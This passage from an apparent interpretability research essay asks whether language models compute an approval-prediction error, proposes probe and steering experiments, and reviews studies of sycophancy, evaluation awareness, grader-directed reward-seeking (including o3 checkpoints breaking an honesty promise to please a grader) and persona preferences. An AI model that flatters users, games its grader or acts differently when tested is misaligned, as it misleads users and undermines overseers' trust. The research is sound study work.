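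These results suggest that Gemma can represent a character who wants approval and write as that character would, which an author can do without caring what the reader thinks. An estimate of the actual user's approval would have to vary with the user, even when the character and the disputed claim stay the same. Suppose two people state the same wrong answer, and one of them has said that she enjoys being corrected. A forecast of their reactions to a correction would be more favorable for her, whereas a habit of adopting stated answers would lead the model to agree with both.

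## What would a prediction error about approval look like?

If a transformer forecasts how its audience will react, the forecast is a value estimate with approval as the reward. Call it expected approval, A(s). The state s is the conversation so far, including anything in it that reveals what the audience likes. An approval-prediction error is the TD error of this estimate:

δ = a + γA(s′) − A(s)

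Here a is the approval received on that step. In the simplest case, the audience gives one verdict and the conversation ends, so a is 0 until the verdict, when it is 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. In this case, with γ = 1, A(s) is the estimated probability that the audience will approve.

While the model is writing, the audience hasn't approved or disapproved yet, so δ is A(s′) − A(s), the change in expected approval from one token to the next. When the audience replies, no more approval can follow, so δ is a − A(s), the actual approval minus the expected approval. A network could compute either of these errors without the other.

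### One correction, two audiences

Suppose Agnes and Carl each tell a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Agnes approves of an answer with probability 0.9 if it agrees with her and 0.2 if it corrects her. Carl approves with probability 0.2 if it agrees with him and 0.9 if it corrects him. Assume the model has learned both users' tastes, represents the claim as false, and is equally likely to agree or to correct. Expected approval starts at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 for both users.

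The model writes a correction, and the user replies with either thanks or a complaint:

| Event | Approval error, Agnes | Approval error, Carl | Correctness error, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the correction | 0.2 − 0.55 = −0.35 | 0.9 − 0.55 = +0.35 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| User says thanks | 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 | 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 | 0 |
| User complains | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | 0 |

The same correction lowers expected approval for Agnes and raises it for Carl. The prediction error about correctness is +0.5 for both, because the model had an even chance of giving the true answer and has now given it. When Agnes and Carl then give the same thanks, the error about approval is large for Agnes and small for Carl, because the model had already predicted Carl's approval.

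If the user says thanks, the two errors add up to +0.45 for both Agnes (−0.35 + 0.8) and Carl (+0.35 + 0.1), because both conversations started at 0.55 and ended in approval. The two cases differ only in timing, so a researcher who averaged a signal over the whole exchange would miss the difference.

The example also depends on the model being able to tell Agnes from Carl. If it assigns each a probability of 0.5, a correction has an expected approval of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, the same as before, and writing it produces no error. A thank-you from either user then produces an error of +0.45. It also raises the probability that the user is Carl to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, so the expected approval of another correction would rise to 0.77. A model could make that update by inferring who the user is, without computing δ.

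The error may also come before the first word of the correction. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B open-ended prompts such as "Think of a food". The post-trained version settled on one topic much more consistently than the base version. The researchers then replaced the information stored at the user's tokens with information from a prompt about another topic. In all eight subject areas, this could make the model wrongly report that somebody else had written the start of its answer. The model therefore seems to plan its answer before it starts writing. If a model likewise decides to correct Agnes as soon as it reads her message, expected approval drops at the end of that message, and writing the correction adds no further error.

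### Five signals that could be mistaken for it

Language models have other signals that would react to some of the same events. The table shows how each would respond in the example, assuming that Agnes and Carl use the same words. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for Agnes and the second is for Carl.

| Signal | Correction written | Thanks | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-prediction error | −0.35 / +0.35 | +0.8 / +0.1 | −0.2 / −0.9 |
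| Surprise, in bits | 1 / 1 | 2.3 / 0.15 | 0.3 / 3.3 |
| Warmth of the words | Same for both | High for both | Low for both |
| Confidence in being correct | Rises from 0.5 to 1 for both | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 |
| User's mood | No change yet | Pleased, for both | Displeased, for both |
| User's belief | Still the false claim, for both | Probably revised, for both | Probably unchanged, for both |

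Only the approval error has opposite signs for Agnes and Carl when the model writes the correction. Expected approval also moves in opposite directions for them, but it stays at its new level until the reply, while the error returns to zero after one step.

### Surprise

The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so rarer events are more surprising. Surprise is never negative, so it cannot distinguish good news from bad. A complaint from Carl, which has a probability of 0.1, has a surprise of 3.3 bits and an approval error of −0.9. Thanks from Agnes have a surprise of 2.3 bits and an approval error of +0.8.

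A related quantity is much easier to confuse with an approval error. The entropy H of a prediction is the average surprise it should lead to, and excess surprise is the actual surprise S minus H. Excess surprise can be negative, when something even more predictable than average happens. For a verdict with two possible outcomes and a probability p of approval, it works out as

S − H = (a − p) × log₂[(1 − p)/p]

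The first factor, a − p, is the approval error at the reply. For Agnes, who approves of corrections with probability 0.2, the second factor is log₂ 4 = 2. Excess surprise is therefore +1.6 bits when she says thanks and −0.4 when she complains, always twice the approval error, so conversations with Agnes alone can't separate excess surprise from approval error. For Carl, the second factor is about −3.2, so excess surprise is −0.3 bits when he says thanks and +2.9 when he complains, and its sign is always opposite to the approval error's. To separate the two, an experiment therefore needs one audience that usually approves and another that usually doesn't.

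There is good evidence that models represent surprise. G. and Lindsey took a fixed text, added one token, varying how likely the model had considered it, and measured the entropy of the model's next prediction. Entropy rose roughly in line with excess surprise, measured relative to H. They also found directions in Llama's activations that track how unlikely the latest token was. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the model's output, and steering towards low surprise reduced it. Llama's activations also encoded entropy, but steering along that representation had only a marginal effect.

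These experiments measure surprise for single tokens, not verdicts, which gives another way to separate it from approval. If Carl approves as expected but writes the unlikely words "Much obliged, professor", token surprise should be high and the approval error small.

G. and Lindsey also found that a model represents surprise and entropy in one part of its activation space when it reads its own text and in a nearly perpendicular part when it reads another model's. A surprise probe fitted on a model's own answers might therefore fail on a user's reply. An approval error could be split the same way, with one direction for shifts in expected approval while the model writes and another for the user's verdict.

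### Confidence in being correct

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four answers and then with an extra option to abstain. A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second much better than the question's difficulty did. For Gemma 3 27B, the researchers built a steering vector by contrasting high- and low-confidence questions, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. Gemma then abstained on between 7.0% and 66.5% of questions, depending on the direction and strength of steering.

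The steering result is a little less direct than it looks, because the vector may partly represent a tendency to abstain. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. In a follow-up analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to probability shifting from the abstain option to the answers. This analysis adds little, because that shift largely determines whether the model abstains.

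Probes give separate evidence of a confidence signal. Gemma's activations just before it answered accounted for 58% of the variation in confidence measured from its output probabilities, and 39% of the variation in the confidence it stated when asked. The activations were much less informative about whether the answer was right, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

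Confidence can also change after the answer is complete, before any audience has replied. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and then judged its own answers, accepting 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones. A probe on the line break immediately after the answer predicted these judgements with an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of the model's stated confidence, its output probabilities and the true correctness of the answer. Among wrong answers, the gap was wider, with 0.958 for the probe and 0.715 for the combination. The line break comes before the instruction to check the answer, so Gemma had already formed this assessment by then.

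A signal that jumps at the end of an answer could therefore be a self-assessment unrelated to the user's coming verdict. To compute the approval error a − A(s) when the user replies, a network must still have access to the expectation it formed earlier. Gemma stores an assessment of its answer at the line break and later uses it to state its confidence, so a model could store expected approval in the same way.

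Controlling for confidence is harder because there may be several confidence signals. *No Answer Needed* (2025) found a direction at the end of the question that separates questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong, before it has written anything. But *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that a direction fitted on ARC's science questions carries over to related subjects and fails on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that measures based on the model's output probabilities were close to chance at detecting errors on TruthfulQA (AUCs of 0.44 to 0.64), because models are confident in the misconceptions. Probes trained on correctness scored 0.80 to 0.94.

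The claim about the Great Wall is also a common misconception. A researcher who subtracted only one of these signals from a candidate approval signal could leave another behind. Comparing Agnes with Carl avoids this problem because the question and the correction are identical in both cases, so every signal about correctness should cancel.

That holds only if the model is sure about the Great Wall. Otherwise a complaint is also evidence that the correction was wrong, and stronger evidence if it comes from Carl, who usually welcomes corrections.

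### Warmth and mood

The best evidence on warmth and mood comes from Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then computed one vector per emotion from the model's activations on these stories.

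In the early layers, these emotion vectors mostly follow the tone of individual words. The vector for an emotion responds about equally whether a user says they feel it or says they don't, and only later layers reflect the negation. A signal found only in early layers would therefore be a poor candidate for a prediction error about approval, because it might just detect friendly words.

Later layers also represent warmth, which affects how much the model agrees with people. The "loving" vector became more active just before Claude's reply in all eight test conversations, whatever the user was feeling. It was also strongly active in the most indulgent parts of sycophantic answers. Claude normally pushed back politely on a user who believed his paintings predicted disasters, but when the researchers steered it with the "loving" vector, it told him not to fear his gift. Steering against the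 vector made Claude blunter. So warmth can make a model more agreeable without the model predicting whether the user will approve.

Rewording the replies would separate warmth from an approval error. If Agnes concedes with a curt "Fine, you're right" and Carl thanks the model effusively, Carl's reply is warmer, but the approval errors are still +0.8 for Agnes and +0.1 for Carl.

The user's mood is a closer rival explanation because, like approval, it belongs to the user. To study it, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a person and an AI assistant each felt a randomly chosen emotion. From each speaker's turns, they computed one set of vectors for that speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. The two sets were nearly perpendicular, so while Claude writes an answer, its activations can represent the user's emotion separately from the assistant's. Renaming the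 speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave very similar vectors, so these representations aren't specific to users and assistants. The vectors for the other speaker also seem to include how the current speaker might react to that person's feelings.

A forecast of how Agnes will feel once she reads the correction would be almost the same as expected approval. But the dialogues fixed each speaker's emotion in advance, so the vectors may represent how the user already feels rather than how they will respond to the answer. Current mood and approval can differ, since someone whose dog has just died may be grateful for a helpful answer and still be sad.

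Emotion vectors active during a user's message don't always reflect the user's mood. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the "terrified" vector rose in Claude's later layers. The "surprised" vector spiked when Claude detected that a contract the user had mentioned wasn't attached, which had little to do with anyone's approval.

These emotion vectors also tend to be active only where an emotion helps to predict the next words. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to find a lasting emotional state for each speaker. It did well on most test scenarios, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. They suggest that the model may retrieve earlier emotions through attention when they are relevant, instead of maintaining a lasting state. If expected approval works this way, it could be missing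 from most tokens of an answer. The equation for δ would still describe the change between the points where the estimate appears, but there would not be an error to record at every token.

### What the user believes and wants

A model also needs to track what the user believes. The early attention heads that Chen and colleagues linked to sycophantic agreement carry such a signal. Probes on these heads' output recovered the user's proposed wrong answer much better than the correct one. Agnes and Carl state the same false belief, so this signal should be the same for both while the model writes its correction. It should change when a user accepts the correction, even if they resent it.

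To predict which of the two will welcome a correction, the model needs some representation of their tastes as well as their beliefs. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, come closest to finding one. They asked language models to score users on nine dimensions, such as how much the user was seeking validation and how likely the user was to be right. Linear probes then predicted these scores from Llama's activations, accounting for 64% of the variation on average in the 70-billion-parameter version.

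Steering Llama towards the assumption that a user wanted validation or emotional support made its answers more validating. The effects on factual questions were weaker and less consistent. Steering towards "the user wants objectivity" had the opposite of the expected effect, making answers vaguer. Cheng and colleagues caution that the directions may capture features of language that are only correlated with these assumptions.

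Expected approval depends partly on the user's taste, which would differ between Agnes and Carl from the start. Taste shouldn't change when the model writes a correction, but expected approval should, because it also depends on the answer. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether Llama combines information about the user and the answer.

A model can also be wrong about what its audience wants. Cheng and colleagues showed people messages that implicitly sought validation and asked what the writer wanted from another person. Reassurance or emotional support made up 94% of the answers, but only 58% when people imagined sending the same messages to an AI. The models' scores for validation-seeking stayed high, averaging above 0.72, so the models may overestimate how much users want to be comforted.

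A researcher should calculate the error from the model's own estimate of how likely the person is to approve. If a model treats Carl as though he were Agnes, it assigns a probability of 0.2 to his approving of a correction, and his thanks should produce an error of +0.8. A researcher who used Carl's true approval rate of 0.9 would predict an error of +0.1 and could wrongly conclude that the model has no approval-prediction error.

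## How could such a signal be detected?

Agnes and Carl disagree about being corrected, so what pleases each of them depends on whether an answer is true. A cleaner experiment would use readers whose preferences are unrelated to whether an answer is true. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment as of December 2026, though any laboratory that can read a model's activations could run one.

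### The set-up

Suppose two readers, Priya and Tom, judge short explanations of scientific facts. Priya tends to approve of explanations with an analogy and disapprove of plain ones, and Tom does the reverse. Half of the explanations in each style contain a mistake, and the mistakes don't affect either reader's verdict.

Each prompt opens with a record of earlier explanations and both readers' verdicts on them. It then names the reader who will judge the next explanation, and it also specifies that a coin toss decides the style. Without the coin toss, the model would predict that it will write in the reader's preferred style, so the start of an analogy for Priya would hardly change its forecast.

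The researchers replay explanations that the model wrote earlier, each with three versions of the line about the reader: Priya will judge it, Tom will judge it, or a program will delete it unread. They record the residual stream throughout the explanation and when the verdict arrives. The prompts differ only in that line, so the explanation's topic, length and correctness can't account for a difference in the activations. The explanations should be the model's own because, as G. and Lindsey found, models represent surprise about their own text differently from surprise about someone else's.

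The verdicts are arbitrary words. If "blue" means approval in half of the prompts and "green" means it in the other half, a probe can't succeed by recognising friendly language. The fixed wording also makes the model's forecast easy to read, because just before the verdict the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "blue" means approval and gets 0.7 while "green" gets 0.3, expected approval, A, is 0.7. To get the forecast halfway through an explanation, the researchers can cut the text off there and add the heading that precedes each verdict.

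They then train one probe to read A during the explanation and another to read the approval error, a − A, when the verdict a arrives. They test both probes on readers left out of training, because a probe that works only for Priya and Tom may just be detecting analogies. Some of these readers should care about something else, such as length or, like Agnes and Carl, being corrected. Others should be paid raters or automatic graders.

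### Why the readers must disagree

A model may generalise from one person's taste to everyone's. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in the closest existing experiment, reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested whether a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers in training. To change those beliefs, they trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents about some authority's preferences, such as double quotation marks over single ones in code.

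The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please one known authority. Documents describing a single authority shifted the code by about the same amount whichever authority it was. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain style and inferred that the leadership must want it too. They then gave two authorities opposite preferences in one copy of the model and swapped the preferences in a second copy. On short programming tasks, the difference between the copies identified the right authority for all three test models.

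Højmark and colleagues put the preferences in documents because a capable model may treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test and respond as the tester seems to want. A record of verdicts is less obvious but carries some of the same risk. But training on documents changes the weights, so the signal could point in a different direction in each trained copy of the model. Records therefore suit the main experiment better, and documents could serve as a check.

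The unread explanations also separate approval from correctness, because no approval can arrive. A should stay at zero while any estimate of correctness moves as usual. But the model might not believe the prompt, or it might have learned in training to expect a grader everywhere. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor at Anthropic that reads activations and detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading. So a small signal in the unread condition would not rule out an approval-prediction error.

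### Turning the dopamine criteria into tests

In Schultz's monkeys, the dopamine burst moved from the juice to the light that predicted it. An approval error should move similarly as the record grows. Suppose the record has n explanations in each style, and Priya approved every analogy and no plain explanation. A cautious learner with no initial opinion would put her chance of approving another analogy at (n + 1)/(n + 2), and another plain explanation at 1/(n + 2). These always average 0.5, so the expected approval is 0.5 before the style becomes clear.

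| Earlier explanations in each style | Error when an analogy begins | Error when Priya approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 8 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| 98 | +0.49 | +0.01 |

If one reader approves of nearly everything and another of nearly nothing, the reader's name alone predicts the verdict, so the error should move even earlier, to the name.

To look for a dip, the researchers leave out a verdict that has always come and go straight to the next question. If A was 0.9, the error should be −0.9 at the first token that shows no verdict is coming, whereas a surprise signal would rise there. With a harsh reader, the result depends on how the network scores silence. If silence and disapproval both count as 0, the signal should dip slightly. If disapproval counts as −1 and silence as 0, as in the self-esteem model, the signal should rise because criticism was expected.

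The remaining criteria need readers who approve of a given style 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the time. These are the odds that Caplin and his colleagues used for lotteries, and they give the same eight combinations of odds and outcome:

| Reader approves of this style | Error after approval | Error after disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 |
| 25% | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 75% | +0.25 | −0.75 |
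| 100% | 0 | – |

The signal should be higher after approval than after disapproval in every row that has both, and it should fall from top to bottom in both columns. It should also be equal in the two cells marked 0, where the reader did exactly what the model expected. This last test requires a long record, because even eight approvals out of eight leave an error of 0.1.

As in the self-esteem experiments, a high correlation with the error isn't enough to identify the signal, because a probe that read only the verdict would have a correlation of 0.80 across the eight combinations. Unlike neuroscientists, the researchers can rerun the same conversation with the other verdict. The model retains nothing between runs, so an unusual verdict in one run doesn't change its predictions in the next.

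### Controls for the probe

A linear probe on Llama 3 70B's residual stream has a weight for each of 8,192 coordinates. If it is trained on fewer examples than that, it can usually fit any labels perfectly, so only its results on readers left out of the training data are evidence of a signal.

To measure how well the procedure does by chance, researchers should rerun all of it, including the search for the best layer, with shuffled labels. They should shuffle by assigning each reader's whole taste to another reader, not by shuffling verdicts prompt by prompt. A thousand prompts about ten readers involve only ten tastes, so chance results vary much more than they would with a thousand unrelated prompts.

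Activations vary with length, topic and position, and almost any direction picks up some of that variation. A trained probe therefore has to outperform random directions that are given the same choice of layers.

The researchers should also train the same probe on a separate text encoder, a model that turns text into vectors and has no part in writing the explanations. If the encoder's vectors work just as well, the words alone contain the information, and the result isn't evidence that the chatbot worked anything out. An outside model can extract a fair amount of information about users. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an auxiliary model read each user's request and passed its internal representation to an 8-billion-parameter Llama through a small trained module. Llama's weights didn't change, but its average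 score for satisfying users' expectations rose from 2.17 to 2.37 out of 5.

A good encoder might also infer Priya's taste from the record. The most useful prompts for comparing it with a probe on the chatbot's activations are therefore those where the chatbot's forecast is wrong. If the chatbot gives Tom an 80% chance of approving of an analogy he will probably dislike, the probe should reproduce that mistake. The encoder is less likely to, because it has no access to the chatbot's reasoning.

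### A warning from evaluation awareness

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, show how a probe can pass one control and fail another. They studied whether six openly available models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts with matched wording, one addressed to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. In its best layer, this direction separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUC above 0.7 in every model, compared with about 0.5 for random directions.

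The researchers then asked whether the direction predicts which benchmark questions lead a model to mention that it may be in a test. A separate model scored 3,000 responses from each model on a scale from 0 (no mention) to 3 (the model changes its answer because of the test). The rank correlation between the direction and this score stayed below 0.19 in every layer of every model. In four of the six models, random directions reached a higher peak correlation than the learned direction. In Qwen3-32B, the learned direction peaked at 0.188 and random ones at 0.134.

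This weakness comes partly from the data, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0, and so many ties limit the correlation. If 5% of responses score 1 and the rest score 0, even a perfect ranking gives a rank correlation of √(3 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.38. For Nemotron, where 0.17% scored above 0, the limit is about 0.07. The baseline was also hard to beat, because it used the best of ten random directions. So the direction may carry a little information about individual responses, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

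A probe for approval could fail in the same way. It might separate Priya's prompts from Tom's perfectly by detecting the name, but still not track changes in A from one explanation to the next. The researchers should test the probe within each reader's prompts as well as between readers.

The study also shows how much an AI judge's labels can depend on its instructions. Under the original instructions, the judge found some evaluation awareness in 3–6% of responses from the post-trained Olmo models. When Heidari and colleagues used looser instructions and asked for a score from 0 to 100, it found some in 57–67%. In most of the extra cases, the model was reasoning about a role it had been given and didn't mention a test. Having the judge choose from fixed verdict words avoids this problem.

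Despite the weak correlation, steering towards the evaluation side of the direction raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points in three of the four models tested. Steering along a direction can therefore change behaviour even if the direction's natural variation predicts very little.

### Changing the signal

Researchers could test whether the model uses expected approval by steering the signal down while it revises a draft. If it does, it should revise more, adding analogies for Priya and removing them for Tom. Steering the signal up should make it leave an unsuitable draft alone.

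How the edits change a draft matters more than how many there are, because confidence also affects how often a model revises. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering along a confidence direction changes how likely a model is to backtrack after proposing an answer. A less confident model might rewrite more drafts for both readers without moving them closer to either reader's taste.

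A measure adapted from Højmark and colleagues separates the two effects:

gap = logit P(analogy for Priya) − logit P(analogy for Tom), where logit p = log[p/(1 − p)]

If 70% of the revised drafts for Priya contain an analogy and 30% of those for Tom do, the gap in log-odds is 1.7. If steering changes the shares to 90% and 10%, the gap grows to 4.4, so the model has become more responsive to its reader. Steering might instead make the model use more analogies for both readers, with shares of 90% and 62%. The log-odds gap then stays at 1.7, and the difference in percentage points shrinks from 40 to 28 only because Priya's share is nearing 100%.

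To test the prediction error itself, researchers could copy the songbird experiments, in which stimulating dopamine neurons after high-pitched syllables raised the bird's pitch. They would pick a reader with no clear preference, add the vector for a positive error when that reader judges an analogy, and then let the model choose the style of its next explanation. If the model learns from the signal, it should use more analogies for that reader without using more for anyone else.

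Removing the signal should make the model worse at tailoring its answers to its reader without affecting how it tracks correctness. Researchers can check that correctness tracking is unaffected by measuring the model's accuracy and the output of a confidence probe before and after the removal. They should also remove a correctness direction and see whether the model still tailors its answers to its reader.

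Zeroing random coordinates isn't a sufficient control for these removals. Xu and colleagues used a better one to test their value neurons. They trained a probe of the same design to predict the next token, then zeroed the 1% of coordinates it relied on most. The model's accuracy averaged 76.4% over four layers, no lower than when it was intact, so coordinates aren't vital just because a probe selected them. An approval experiment could use the same control and also zero coordinates chosen by a probe for the explanation's style.

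### Comparing kinds of training

The experiment would be more informative if the researchers ran it on a base model and two copies of it, one trained on human preferences and the other trained only on checkable answers. If preference training creates the signal, only the copy trained on preferences should have it. If predicting human text is enough to create it, all three models should have it. If both trained copies have it and the base model doesn't, reinforcement learning in general may be responsible.

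The Qwen models that Xu and colleagues compared could provide the base model and the copy trained on checkable answers, but someone would still need to train a matching copy on preferences alone. A plain transcript of explanations and verdicts would work for the base model too, since it can continue a transcript without chat training.

The researchers should fit a new probe for each model. Heidari and colleagues followed their evaluation direction through four stages of training in the Olmo models. The base models already separated tests from ordinary use, and the later stages separated them better. The directions from the three later stages were almost identical (cosine at least 0.998), but their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. A probe fitted to a later stage could therefore miss part of a signal in the base model.

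Training without human ratings can still make a model more sensitive to an audience. Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing tasks, and 9% if they had described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate set of coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, but its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. A model trained on checkable answers might therefore have a signal that tracks graders' approval but not users'.

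### Whose approval to predict

Invented readers' reactions are more clear-cut than real people's, so the researchers should also test the probes on real reactions. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to note their private thoughts while they used one of 20 language models. The 10,174 notes, which the models couldn't see, cover people's reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the replies.

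These notes are better labels than users' next messages. On a scale from 1 to 5, an AI judge gave the next messages 2.00 for how well they covered the user's reaction. There were also 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes, compared with 450 in the messages from the same conversations. But 72.2% of the reactions were affirmations, so a probe that always predicted approval would look fairly accurate. Asking people to write down their reactions may also sharpen those reactions.

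Language models guess these reactions poorly. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.54 out of 5 for similarity to the real reaction, even though their input included the user's next message when there was one. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness. They collected 34,876 expectations that users had revealed in follow-up messages, an average of 2.91 per conversation. When six models each made ten guesses from the opening request alone, the best anticipated about 40% of these expectations. Most of the six were small, and the best at satisfying users was GPT-4o, so current models may do better.

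If a model's forecast of approval correlates with real approval at 0.4, a probe that reads the forecast perfectly will also correlate with real approval at only 0.4. Real reactions are therefore more useful for measuring how good the model's forecasts are than for training the probe. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) offers a template for the human side of such a study. It measures how users rate an assistant in everyday tasks separately from changes in their opinions and the quality of their finished writing.

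### How existing studies score

Two studies have used probes to detect sycophancy, which is related to an audience's approval. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes linear probes that predict whether a model will abandon a correct answer for an incorrect one. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) describes probes that estimate, at the end of each sentence, how strongly a reasoning model leans towards the user's wrong answer. A simple rule based on the word "user" was right only 50–56% of the time, so vocabulary doesn't explain the probes' success. The labels in both studies describe the model's behaviour rather than the user's approval, and a model can agree with a user who would rather be corrected.

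The table gives scores for the main candidates from earlier experiments, including the TD features that Demircan and colleagues found, the two axes from Jiang and colleagues, and the welfare axis from the maze.

| Signal | Approval varied separately from success | Size depends on expectation | No response to a fully expected outcome | Changing the signal changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD features in Llama | No | Partly | Not tested | Yes, with weak controls |
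| "Dopamine neurons" | No | Partly | Excluded from the data | Not tested |
| Value axis | No | Not tested | No, it stays high | Yes, for confidence and backtracking |
| Boundary axis | No | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, for choosing words |
| Welfare axis | Partly, through repeated rejection | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, for confidence and backtracking |
| Beliefs about the grader | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, but through training on documents |

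None of these studies tested whether a response to approval moves to an earlier cue, or dips when expected approval fails to arrive. The only full "yes" in the first column is for a study of behaviour, which didn't look for a value estimate or a prediction error in the activations.

Højmark and colleagues cite work at Anthropic on Claude Fable 5. The model's activations differ between training tasks that are easy to cheat on and those that are hard to cheat on, and steering against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is causal evidence that a model can represent an audience and act on that representation, but it doesn't show that the model forecasts the grader's verdict or computes an error when the verdict arrives.

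### What a null result would mean

If no probe finds an approval error, the researchers should first check the model's forecasts. A model that gives Priya and Tom the same chance of approving of an analogy hasn't learned their tastes, so it can't compute the error. The experiment would then need a longer record or a more capable model. If the model with identical forecasts still writes more analogies for Priya when it can choose, it may have learned a habit of matching its style to the reader without forecasting the verdict.

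A model might also forecast the verdicts well without computing prediction errors. This is quite likely in a transformer, because attention can use the whole record for every forecast. The model could recount Tom's verdicts on analogies for each explanation, without keeping a stored estimate that needs correcting. A running estimate is more useful to an animal, because it can't replay its past so exactly.

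Finally, the method might miss an error signal that is there, for instance because the network spreads it over many features, as some dopamine neurons seem to do. To test the method's sensitivity, the researchers could train a copy of the model so that one direction in its residual stream carries a − A, check that the whole procedure finds this planted signal, and then make the signal fainter until the procedure fails. A null result in the original model would then rule out an error signal of that form above a known strength.

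## Would such a signal mean that the model wants approval?

If a laboratory ran the experiment with Priya and Tom and found a signal that passed every test, that signal would be an approval-prediction error. But it might reflect the hopes of a character in a story the model is writing, such as an actor waiting for his first reviews, or of an agent whose moves the model is predicting, as in Llama's grid task, rather than the model's own hopes.

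The assistant that users talk to is a character, in the sense that developers train the model to write what a helpful assistant would say. The same model can also write as a villain or a mathematician. If the model wants anything, the desire might belong to the model as a whole or only to one of these characters.

### A probe trained on choices

The closest evidence comes from preferences between tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to do, from a pool of 6,000. They used these choices to score each task, much as a reward model learns scores from raters' choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the residual stream at the end of the task's text.

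On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlations on that topic were still about 0.83 and 0.87. In both models, the probe did better than one trained on the output of a separate text encoder.

Gilg and colleagues call the probe's weights the preference vector. In Gemma's layer 23, they added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. The chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% at the strongest negative setting to 99% at the strongest positive one. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The preference vector's effect is unusually strong for steering, but the researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the data, and the method had no comparable effect in Qwen.

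Next, they told Gemma that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and wrote a reply fulfilling each request. The table gives the average score of the harmful replies minus that of the harmless ones.

| | Plain assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

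The encoder received the same conversations, including the persona, and its probe still gave the harmless replies higher scores. So the change of sign probably reflects how Gemma evaluates the replies while playing Kross, and not just the words in the prompt. The sign changed only in Gemma, at the end of the reply. The gap shrank without changing sign in Qwen, and at the end of the request in both models.

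### Whose preference is it?

The researchers gave Gemma six personas in all, including a mathematician, a contrarian and a slacker. They measured each persona's choices, then applied the probe they had trained on the plain assistant. If the probe detected only the assistant's preferences, its scores should match another persona's choices about as well as those preferences do. The scores matched better for all six personas. The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's and at +0.24 with the probe's scores. The second correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation, but it is positive. The assistant's vector also steered all six personas, moving their choices from about 5% to 95% on average.

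These characters therefore seem to share some of the mechanism for ranking tasks, though they rank them differently. If one agent with fixed preferences were playing every character, some of those preferences should appear in all of them. Gilg and colleagues looked for such a shared preference and found no clear sign of one. When a probe trained on one persona mispredicted another's preferences, its predictions leaned towards those of the first persona and were no closer to the assistant's than to the mathematician's.

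The sharing also has limits. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe did not work on the new model (r = −0.10). But in a smaller Llama model, a probe worked on all 11 characters that other researchers had trained into the weights.

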